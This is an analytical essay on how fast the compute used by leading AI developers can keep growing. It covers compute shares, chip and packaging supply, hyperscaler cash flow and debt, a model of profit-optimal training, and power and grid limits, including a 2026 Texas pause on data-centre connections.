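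The leaders' share could also stop well short of 100%. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (1991) compared two models of how American farmers took up semi-dwarf wheat. The one that allowed the ceiling on adoption to change and farmers to abandon the new varieties fitted the data better. Some compute is similarly hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to obtain. Dean expected users in China to account for about 13% of the world total in 2027, and Google and Meta need large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and videos to show.

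### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

In May 2026, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI how much compute each leading developer used, regardless of who owned the chips. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. How many H100-equivalents that capacity can run depends on the mix of chips. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

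The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a larger error because OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source. The figure is at least consistent with Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. For xAI, most of the estimate comes from the two Colossus sites.

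Google and Meta do not disclose how many of their chips their AI labs use. Epoch estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running. Google says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. It similarly guesses that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's chips.

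Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated all five estimates in September. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the world total, which is 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to install.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
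| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

In May, Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of the compute in operation. The September figures put their share at 18%, or 24% if installation takes two quarters.

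It is harder to say how fast that share is rising. Epoch estimates that the two companies had a combined total of about 593,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so their compute grew by a factor of 4.9 in 2025. If the chips in operation tripled that year, as cumulative sales did, the companies' share rose from 11% to 18%.

Epoch finds slower growth when it estimates OpenAI's compute from cloud spending instead of electrical capacity. This method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, an increase of 3.2 times, which is barely faster than the world's. Anthropic's growth is also uncertain, because its 2024 figure comes from spending and its 2025 figure from power. Its spending on cloud compute rose only 2.7 times between those years. Both companies probably outgrew the rest of the industry, but it is unclear by how much.

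The two companies' compute bills also suggest that their share of world capacity is rising. The bills are growing threefold and fourfold a year, while world capacity is growing 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's November figures. If a dollar bought as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, the companies' combined share would rise from 18% to 24%. If it bought 45% more, in line with the recent trend in chip prices, their share would reach 35%. Rental prices rose sharply early in the year, which supports the lower figure, but the companies pay older contract prices for much of the compute they use.

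### Slower leaders or a faster build-out

Josh You illustrates the limit with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 84% after five. A year later, they would need 112% of the world's compute.

The problem starts well before that. In the first year, everyone else's compute grows 2.75 times, since (3 − 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 2.75. For the world total to exactly triple each year while the leaders' compute quadruples, everyone else's growth has to slow every year, falling to only 28% in the fifth, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

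If everyone else instead keeps growing 2.75-fold a year, the ratio of the leaders' share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 4/2.75, or about 1.45, each year. The leaders' share then follows the Fisher–Pry curve.

| Year | Leaders' share, world growing 3× | Everyone else's growth over the next year | Leaders' share, everyone else growing 2.75× | World growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
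| 0 | 20% | 2.75× | 20% | 3.00× |
| 1 | 27% | 2.64× | 27% | 3.08× |
| 2 | 36% | 2.45× | 35% | 3.18× |
| 3 | 47% | 2.10× | 43% | 3.29× |
| 4 | 63% | 1.28× | 53% | 3.41× |
| 5 | 84% | impossible | 62% | 3.52× |

After five years the leaders have 62% of the world's compute, instead of the 84% they would have if the total had kept tripling each year, because their own growth has raised the total's growth from 3 times a year to about 3.5. The world stock would then be 331 times its starting size, compared with 243 times under steady tripling, and chipmakers would have to produce the extra chips.

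If chip makers and data-centre builders can't more than triple the total each year, the leaders have to slow down. If the leaders' share follows the same S-curve to 62% while the total triples each year, their own growth falls from 4 times a year to about 3.4 after five years, and keeps falling towards 3. Josh You says that either OpenAI and Anthropic will speed up the whole build-out to match their pace, or the cloud and semiconductor industries will hold them back. A mix of the two is also possible. Once the leaders' share stops rising, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling AI capex every year.

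The slowdown would be mild. The leaders' compute would triple each year instead of quadrupling, so it would double every 7.6 months instead of every 6.

That limit could come sooner than the illustration implies, because the world's total compute is now less than tripling each year. Starting from 18% of the total at the end of 2025, developers that quadruple their compute each year while the world's grows 2.6 times would need all of it after 3.9 years, in late 2029, compared with 5.6 years using Josh You's original numbers. If chip production slows, the leading developers will run out of share to gain sooner, as long as they can keep paying for their own growth.

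The developers' share of new compute nears its limit before their share of total compute does. In Josh You's version, the two developers take 30% of the compute added in the first year and 95% in the fifth. In a 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a figure of about a third for the leading labs' share of new compute. That would put the industry near the start of the table, though "the labs" may include more than two companies.

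The leading AI developers have the money to bid for a larger share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That need not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from using a larger share, because both mostly rent their chips.

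Much of the compute that others use is under long-term contract, so a developer may have to buy out the current user to get it. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025.

### Shares of chip output

AI's share of advanced chip production has a similar ceiling. Dean estimated that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the wafers processed on the N5 and N3 production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Phone and computer processors used much of the rest. AI chip makers could therefore expand for years by taking over existing lines. Dean estimated that even if they doubled their output every year, they would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027.

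He expected the supply of wafers to become a constraint after 2027, slowing growth in the number of AI chips from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. He also assumed that chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful each year. Together, these figures imply that growth in the computing power produced would fall from a factor of about 2.2 a year to about 1.7.

AI may already use most of the capacity on the newest lines. According to StationLM's summary of an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, AI's share of N3 wafers is close to 86%. If that is right, giving AI all the remaining wafers would produce a one-time increase of only about 16% in its N3 supply. The figure is second-hand and excludes the older N5 lines that Dean included, so the two estimates do not show a trend.

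Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not wafers, limited AI chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Advanced packaging joins processors to memory, and HBM is the fast memory that AI chips need. AI chips already used most of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity when Dean wrote in April 2025. They could take little more from other chips, so packaging output for AI could grow only as fast as TSMC built new lines. AI has more room to take a larger share of memory production, because HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and manufacturers also make DRAM for phones and computers.

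### Shares inside one company

Google and Meta can give their AI labs more compute without buying chips, by moving it from other parts of the business. Dean expected Google to raise the share of its compute devoted to developing advanced AI from 30% to 90% by the end of 2027, and Meta to go from 30% to 80%. Epoch estimates that both companies had already reached about half by the end of 2025, so neither could do much more than double its lab's compute this way. Google would also have to turn away cloud customers, and it has said that just over half of its machine-learning compute will go to the cloud business in 2026.

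A single training run usually uses a much smaller share of a developer's compute, which leaves more room for growth. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations in a year, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would use a little over 2% of that total. A run on half the fleet for four months would use a sixth of the total and be about seven times as large as Grok 4's. That sevenfold increase equals 17 months of growth at 4 times a year, and a developer can make it only once. Making the run much longer brings little benefit, because later runs with better chips and methods soon overtake it.

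OpenAI seems to have recently devoted a smaller share of its compute to training. In 2024 it spent about 25% of its compute on inference (running finished models for users), according to StationLM's summary, which cites Epoch AI. By 2025, Epoch AI estimates, inference and research each took about half. If OpenAI's total compute quadrupled while the share for research and training fell from three quarters to half, the compute for research and training grew only 2.7 times. In 2024, most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

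Dean expected two opposing shifts to largely cancel out. In his forecast, the leading company's share of world compute triples, from 6% when it trains a model in early 2025 to 18% when it trains one in late 2027. Over the same period, the fraction of its compute used for training falls from 40% to 20%, as it gives more to experiments and to generating training data. The share of world compute that goes into training its newest model therefore rises by only half, from 2.4% to 3.6%.

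## Limits set by cash, borrowing and revenue

A company can take a larger share of the world's chips only if it can pay for them. Until this year the hyperscalers paid mostly out of the cash their existing businesses brought in, which grows much more slowly than their spending. Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it invests) grew about 23%.

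In June, Epoch AI projected that the companies' capex would overtake what they earned around the third quarter of 2026. If they could spend only what they earned, capex growth would then have to fall from 70% to 23%, with AI spending still below 1% of world output. Finance can therefore slow growth years before AI spending approaches the peaks that railway spending reached.

Capex growth above 23% a year requires money from savings, lenders, shareholders or customers. The five companies' operating cash flow is running at about $724 billion a year. If capex starts at that level and both keep growing at their current rates, the yearly shortfall is $340 billion after one year, $1 trillion after two and $2.2 trillion after three.

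### Cash flow to the third quarter of 2026

The five companies' capex now exceeds their operating cash flow. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, a Reuters analysis (Murugaboopathy, 2026), found that their operating cash flow rose 29% from a year earlier to $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their capex doubled to $556.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow, which is operating cash flow less capex, went from a surplus of $143.5 billion to a deficit of $14 billion, the first deficit in data going back to 2011.

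Three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The figures below come from the Financial Times, as relayed by Finance.ua.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Crossover on Epoch AI's June trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
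| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Oracle started spending more cash than it generated before the other three did. In its financial year to May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion and generated $32 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

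Epoch AI's date for the group was about right, but Alphabet and Meta turned negative three or four quarters ahead of their own trend lines. Part of Alphabet's deficit came from a one-off payment of $5.2 billion during the quarter towards a European Commission fine from 2018. Without it, the deficit would have been $3.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). A single quarter can also mislead because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Over the past twelve months the four companies in the table still had a combined surplus of $62.4 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

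A company can report a profit while spending more cash than it takes in. Amazon reported a profit of $20.7 billion for the quarter in which it ran its largest cash deficit (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*, 2026). A company pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's working life, which Alphabet sets at six years. This deduction is called depreciation. If capex grows 70% a year and equipment lasts six years, depreciation equals only about 30% of current capex, because most of the equipment is new.

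The reported figures are close to that. Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026), which draws on research from the investment bank Jefferies, puts the four companies' depreciation at $44.5 billion in the second quarter, when they spent about $165 billion. If capex stopped growing, depreciation would keep rising for about six years, until it matched capex. Fast growth in capex therefore strains cash before it strains profits.

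Profits can also include gains that bring in no cash. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its stake in Anthropic.

### Where the rest of the money can come from

The five companies have already used most of the cash they could free by paying shareholders less. They cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, to $13.6 billion. They still paid $37 billion in dividends, which investors treat as a commitment. Cancelling all the remaining buybacks and dividends would have covered another 9% of capex, or about two months of capex growth at 70% a year.

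Savings can cover a deficit for longer, at least at Alphabet, which held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, enough for five quarters of capex at its current rate. Meta had $82.45 billion, about as much as its long-term debt. A company can spend these reserves only once, and both companies have chosen to raise outside money before using them up.

**Debt.** Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet raised about $29 billion. How much a company can borrow depends on the cash it can expect to have when payments fall due. Those payments are harder to meet for AI chips than they were for railways, because lenders want their money back before the chips lose their value. A loan repaid in equal instalments over five years costs 23.6 cents a year for each dollar borrowed at 5.75% interest and 25.4 cents at 8.5%, so the short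 life of the equipment matters much more than the interest rate.

Anthropic's buildout is the best evidence that lenders will fund AI spending that isn't fully backed by an established company's profits. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, which Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt is for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If the lease payments repaid all the chip debt in that time, they would come to roughly $8 billion a year, close to all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan.

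Lenders accepted this partly because Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest portion with that protection pays 5.75% interest. Lenders also lent $4.5 billion without it, at 8.5%. Google gave similar support to the separate loans for the data centres. Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, and the unprotected portion shows some willingness among lenders to rely on Anthropic alone to repay.

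But guarantors can also cover only a limited amount. Broadcom and the lenders describe the deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The first deal covers a little over one gigawatt, and Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on it. Twenty deals on the same terms could expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion, less whatever developers had already repaid. Google, the other guarantor, now runs a deficit.

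Leases let a company use equipment before paying for it, and much of what the hyperscalers owe does not yet appear in their capex. Meta owns a fifth of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that include leases yet to begin. Such contracts keep spending up for a while even if the company's prospects worsen, and they leave less room for new borrowing.

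**New shares.** A company doesn't have to repay shareholders, so it can sell shares to pay for projects too risky for a lender. Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion this way, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). It would raise $60 billion of that by selling shares gradually on the stock exchange from early 2027. Alphabet enlarged its share offerings to $84.75 billion earlier in 2026.

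The share price limits how much a company can raise by selling new shares. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its third-quarter results, cutting its market value by about half a trillion dollars to roughly $3.3 trillion. At that price, issuing $84.75 billion of new shares would increase the share count by about 2.5%, reversing a little more than a year of buybacks at Alphabet's 2020–2025 pace. Existing shareholders can tolerate that once. If the company needed several times as much each year, their stakes would shrink visibly, and they would accept this only if they expected profits to grow faster.

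Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply Meta, have shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of its shares. That is about 5% of the total, too little to pay for much of the buildout, but it would tie the suppliers' finances more closely to Meta's.

A customer that pays for computing power in advance is in effect lending to its supplier. In the largest AI deals, however, customers usually promise to pay later, and the supplier can borrow against that promise, as with Anthropic's leases. Google Cloud has $561 billion of signed contracts that it has not yet turned into revenue. Those contracts make its spending less risky, but the cash arrives as Google delivers the service. Prepayment would also only shift the financing problem to the customer, because a developer such as Anthropic would have to raise the money itself.

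### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The Swiss bank UBS forecasts AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. Growth would fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, and the yearly increase from $400 billion to $100 billion, which puts the inflection point in 2027. Spending would level off at about 1.1% of world output, well below the 3% it would reach if the United States and China both had railway-sized booms.

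Growth in purchases of computing power would slow less than growth in spending. If price-performance keeps improving by 45% a year, UBS's figures imply that companies would buy about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, and 1.55 times as much in 2028 as in 2027.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, has a higher figure than UBS for 2027. The two count different companies, so the gap may be a poor guide to how fast either expects spending to grow. The choice of companies greatly affects the total. Fitzgerald's four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, by his estimate. He leaves out SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres that year, up from $88.1 billion of investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Adding SpaceX brings the total to almost $1.3 trillion, without counting Oracle or any other company.

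Company statements support the forecast of a large rise in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion, and Alphabet says its capex will increase significantly. Neither has given a figure, and investors are nervous about how large it will be. In CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), a fund manager at Check Capital said that $300 billion from Alphabet could scare the market. That would be about 50% more than Alphabet's 2026 guidance of $195–205 billion, which is slower growth than this year's.

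There is less evidence for 2028. Oracle has said that its capex will fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. It was the first of the five companies to spend more on capex than it generated in operating cash flow. Its capex rose from 47% of that cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, and it has planned to raise $45–50 billion in debt and equity. The planned cut is consistent with the company with the least spare cash slowing first, but it is weak evidence about Microsoft's or Amazon's plans.

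Analysts have also had trouble forecasting a year that had already begun. Their average estimate of the five companies' 2026 capex rose about 50%, from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July. That is more than the 40% growth UBS expects between 2026 and 2027.

### Why revenue has to grow with spending

Lenders and shareholders will fund a deficit for as long as they expect the equipment to pay for itself. The five-year loan at 5.75% costs 23.6 cents a year per dollar borrowed. If half of AI revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, each dollar of equipment must bring in about 47 cents of revenue a year. On those assumptions, the $1 trillion that companies are investing in AI in 2026 must produce roughly $470 billion a year for five years. Buildings last longer than chips, so they need to bring in less revenue per dollar each year, which lowers the total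 but doesn't change its order of magnitude.

If spending grows 70% a year, the revenue needed to justify it must grow just as fast. If revenue grows only 40%, each dollar of equipment earns 18% less every year. Revenue can lag spending because data centres take time to build and customers take time to adopt the services they run, so investors act on the revenue they expect. Spending can therefore grow faster than revenue for several years, and can fall quickly if expectations change.

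Spending on equipment can fall while revenue is still rising, because investment in new capacity depends on how much revenue increases. Economists call this the accelerator. Suppose a company needs $2 of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue. Ignoring replacements, it buys $200 of equipment when revenue rises from $100 to $200, and another $200 worth when revenue rises to $300. If revenue then reaches $350, it buys only $100 worth, half as much as the year before.

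### A model of profitable training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, apply similar reasoning to a developer that trains a language model and sells its output. The developer chooses the number of parameters in the model (n), the number of tokens of training data (d) and the number of tokens it sells (t), a token being a short piece of text. Three equations describe its position:

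q = min(an^α, bd^β)

p = ωf(q) − δt

profit = pt − (6nd + 2nt)/E

Doubling both the parameters and the training data raises the model's quality, q, by about 23% when α and β are both around 0.3. a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data. The price of a token, p, rises with quality and falls as the developer sells more tokens, at rates that depend on the constants ω and δ. Training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes 6nd operations, and serving t tokens to customers takes 2nt. A dollar buys E operations.

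Everything turns on f, which describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. It has one adjustable number, γ:

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ

At γ = −1, every extra unit of quality adds the same amount to the price customers will pay. At γ = 0, the formula becomes ln q, so quality has to double each time to add the same amount. Hao and Merrill use γ = 0 as their default, with significant uncertainty.

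They then estimate how fast a profit-maximising developer would raise its training spending, using Epoch AI's May estimates that hardware improves 1.37-fold and training methods threefold each year. The model gives an upper limit of 4.11-fold growth a year at γ = 0. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which they conclude is faster than profit can justify. Present growth would pay only if γ were about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that customers' willingness to pay barely weakens as models improve.

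That comparison mixes units, because the fivefold growth is in operations and the limit of 4.11 is in dollars. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations every year, compute can grow fivefold a year with spending growing only 3.65-fold, which is within the limit.

The conclusion still holds for another reason. The limit of 4.11 is very loose. In this model, the developer's maximum revenue is ω²f(q)²/4δ, which at γ = 0 grows with the square of ln q. Even if quality doubled every year, maximum revenue would go from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 times its starting level, so its annual growth factor would keep falling towards 1. Spending that grew 3.65 times a year would eventually exceed that maximum.

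At γ = −1, revenue grows roughly with the square of quality. On the same inputs, quality would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year and revenue by a factor of 4.9, much faster than spending. Revenue and spending grow at the same rate when γ is about −0.82, close to Hao and Merrill's break-even value. If hardware stopped improving, spending and compute would grow at the same rate, and fivefold growth would exceed the model's limits even at γ = −1.

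Hao and Merrill assume that the developer has no competitors, gets its training data free and cannot use its AI models to speed up its own research. Relaxing these assumptions could change the answer. Competition, for example, would push prices down, but it might also make each developer spend more for fear of falling behind. Hao and Merrill also assume that customers' willingness to pay does not rise faster than quality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a claim similar to the one they rule out, writing that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". If he is right, spending could profitably grow faster than in any version of the model.

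### What revenue has done so far

In 2026, revenue at the leading developers has grown faster than their spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's was over $40 billion. The two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year, while their compute bills were growing three- or fourfold a year. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute bill of about $40 billion a year, and the company told investors it expected a profit in the third quarter.

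Cloud revenue is also growing faster. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion. These results suggest that there is demand for what the new data centres produce.

AI revenue still falls short of what the spending needs. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew 38% in the year to the second quarter, about half as fast as capex, and Business Today reports that 85% of hyperscalers' cloud revenue comes from outside AI. At that share, AI brought in about $19 billion of the quarter's $126 billion in cloud revenue. Some of that $19 billion came from AI developers such as Anthropic, so adding it to the developers' own revenue would count the same money twice.

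OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about a tenth of this year's AI capex. If their revenue tripled every year while capex grew 70% a year, it would reach half of capex, roughly the proportion needed in the loan example, in nearly three years. It would then be about $2.2 trillion a year, more than three times Walmart's in 2024. Other companies' AI sales would bring the date forward, but revenue would still have to grow extraordinarily fast.

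Not every sign of demand favours bigger models. According to the headline of the Financial Times story, Anthropic's best model struggles to attract users while cheaper tools do well. If customers settle for a cheaper model once it is good enough, that suggests a γ nearer 0, where ever-larger training runs do not pay for themselves.

AI could reduce the cash that has paid for it. Growth in Google's search advertising slowed more than expected in the third quarter. Philipp Schindler, the company's chief business officer, attributed this to people using AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine. Google is still experimenting with advertisements in AI Mode. Search and other advertising brought in $82 billion that quarter, over two and a half times as much as the cloud business.

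### Why level investment adds nothing to growth

Computing infrastructure has doubled its share of US GDP, from 0.7% to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its direct contribution to growth depends on how much it rises:

contribution to growth = share of GDP in the previous year × growth in investment

If data-centre investment starts at 1.4% of GDP, a 70% rise adds almost 1 percentage point to that year's GDP growth, before subtracting imported equipment, and a 37% rise adds about half a point. If investment then stays at its new level, it adds nothing to growth, even though the country is spending as much on data centres as it did the year before. A 25% fall from 1.4% of GDP subtracts 0.35 points.

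UBS forecasts that AI investment will rise by $400 billion in 2027, equal to about 0.3% of world output, and by another $100 billion in 2028, or about 0.07%. Investment would be at a record in 2028 but would add less than a quarter as much to growth as it had the year before. Once data centres are running, they can still raise output if people use them in ways that make other businesses more productive.

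Rising capex lifts the combined profits of chip makers and their customers, because chip makers record a sale as revenue straight away while the buyer spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Jefferies estimates that earnings per share will grow 48% a year in 2026–27 for the AI companies in the S&P 500, compared with 12% for the rest of the index. Once capex levels off, chip makers' sales stop growing while their customers' depreciation continues to rise. Combined profits then fall unless AI revenue grows enough to offset the depreciation, and lower profits make it harder for the buyers to sell shares or borrow to buy more chips.

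## Limits set by power, chips, data and time

A developer with enough money still needs chips, electricity to run them, data to train on and time to finish. If it has power for a million chips but can buy only half a million, the spare power adds nothing. The input that runs out first sets the size of its largest training run:

largest run = the smallest of the runs that power, chips, data and time would each allow

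Farmers know this rule as the law of the minimum, which the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised. A crop's yield depends on its scarcest nutrient, however plentiful the others are. Adding more of that nutrient raises the yield only until another becomes the scarcest.

More spending can ease some of these limits sooner than others, but it cannot ease the limit that the speed of light sets on how fast signals travel. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years. A new transmission line takes about ten years and a new chip factory takes four or five, and extra money shortens those times only a little.

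Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) was the first full accounting of these limits. It estimated the largest training run each would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
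| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (minimum time per training step) | present network designs | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power most likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats growth at recent rates to 2030 as technically feasible.

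### Power

An Nvidia H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, counting cooling, networking and other overheads. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of these chips for 72 days, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP of compute and 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

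To estimate supply, Epoch started with about 40 GW of American data-centre capacity in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

AI's 30 GW is what remains after other uses, so it depends heavily on how fast total capacity is assumed to grow. At 10% a year, only 12 GW would remain; at 30%, 134 GW would. This is the main reason the range for a single run is so wide, at 2 to 45 GW.

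Power plants are cheap compared with the chips they supply. Epoch estimates that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they use. Even with carbon capture, building and running the plant would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, though Epoch expected this to rise to 40% by 2030. Getting the electricity to the chips is harder than paying for the plants. New generators in the United States waited five years on average for a grid connection, and buyers could wait two years for a transformer.

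Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need about 10 GW, if their power demand keeps growing 2.1 times a year. The power needed depends on how long a run lasts. By the 2024 calculation, a 2030 run that took 72 days, as Llama's did, would need 17 GW.

Electricity use has grown faster than either study assumed. In July 2026, Epoch AI said that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use. The 2024 study's central estimate was that AI in the United States would reach 30 GW only in 2030. *AI in 2030* started from 10 terawatt-hours of AI electricity use in 2023, which would reach 80 terawatt-hours in 2026 if it doubled every year. By comparison, a constant draw of 20 GW uses 175 terawatt-hours a year.

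The difficulty with power is delivering several gigawatts to one place. Total world supply is still far from being the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if its consumption grew 1.6-fold a year, and 2.4% if it doubled every year.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 now holds that record, and its projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 0.9 GW at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 chips. If the record keeps doubling at the same pace, it would pass 5 GW, the top of the 2024 range for one campus, in the second half of 2028.

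In June, Epoch AI's list of construction projects had ten sites due to reach at least a million H100-equivalents each by April 2028, up from one in July 2026. Together the ten would hold about 19 million, nearly as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, though some sites will probably be late.

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run between sites. Each site processes a different part of the data, and the sites exchange their updates to the model. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, signal delay makes each exchange take at least 110 milliseconds, which would allow a 300-day run of up to 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With one present-day switch at each site, the updates to a model with 16 trillion parameters take about five seconds to exchange, which limits the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can raise this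 limit fairly cheaply by installing more switches and fibre, which Epoch AI expected to allow runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

### Grid connections and the Texas pause

Three of the ten sites, two at Abilene and Google's at Goodnight, are in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to pause new data centre connections to the state's grid until they had audited the projects' financing and their use of power and water. Large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests were for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

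The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then postponed Batch Zero, its first study of how much power it could give each project in a large group. It also barred data centres of 75 megawatts or more from switching on. About 300 large data centres could face delays, though many other projects fall outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

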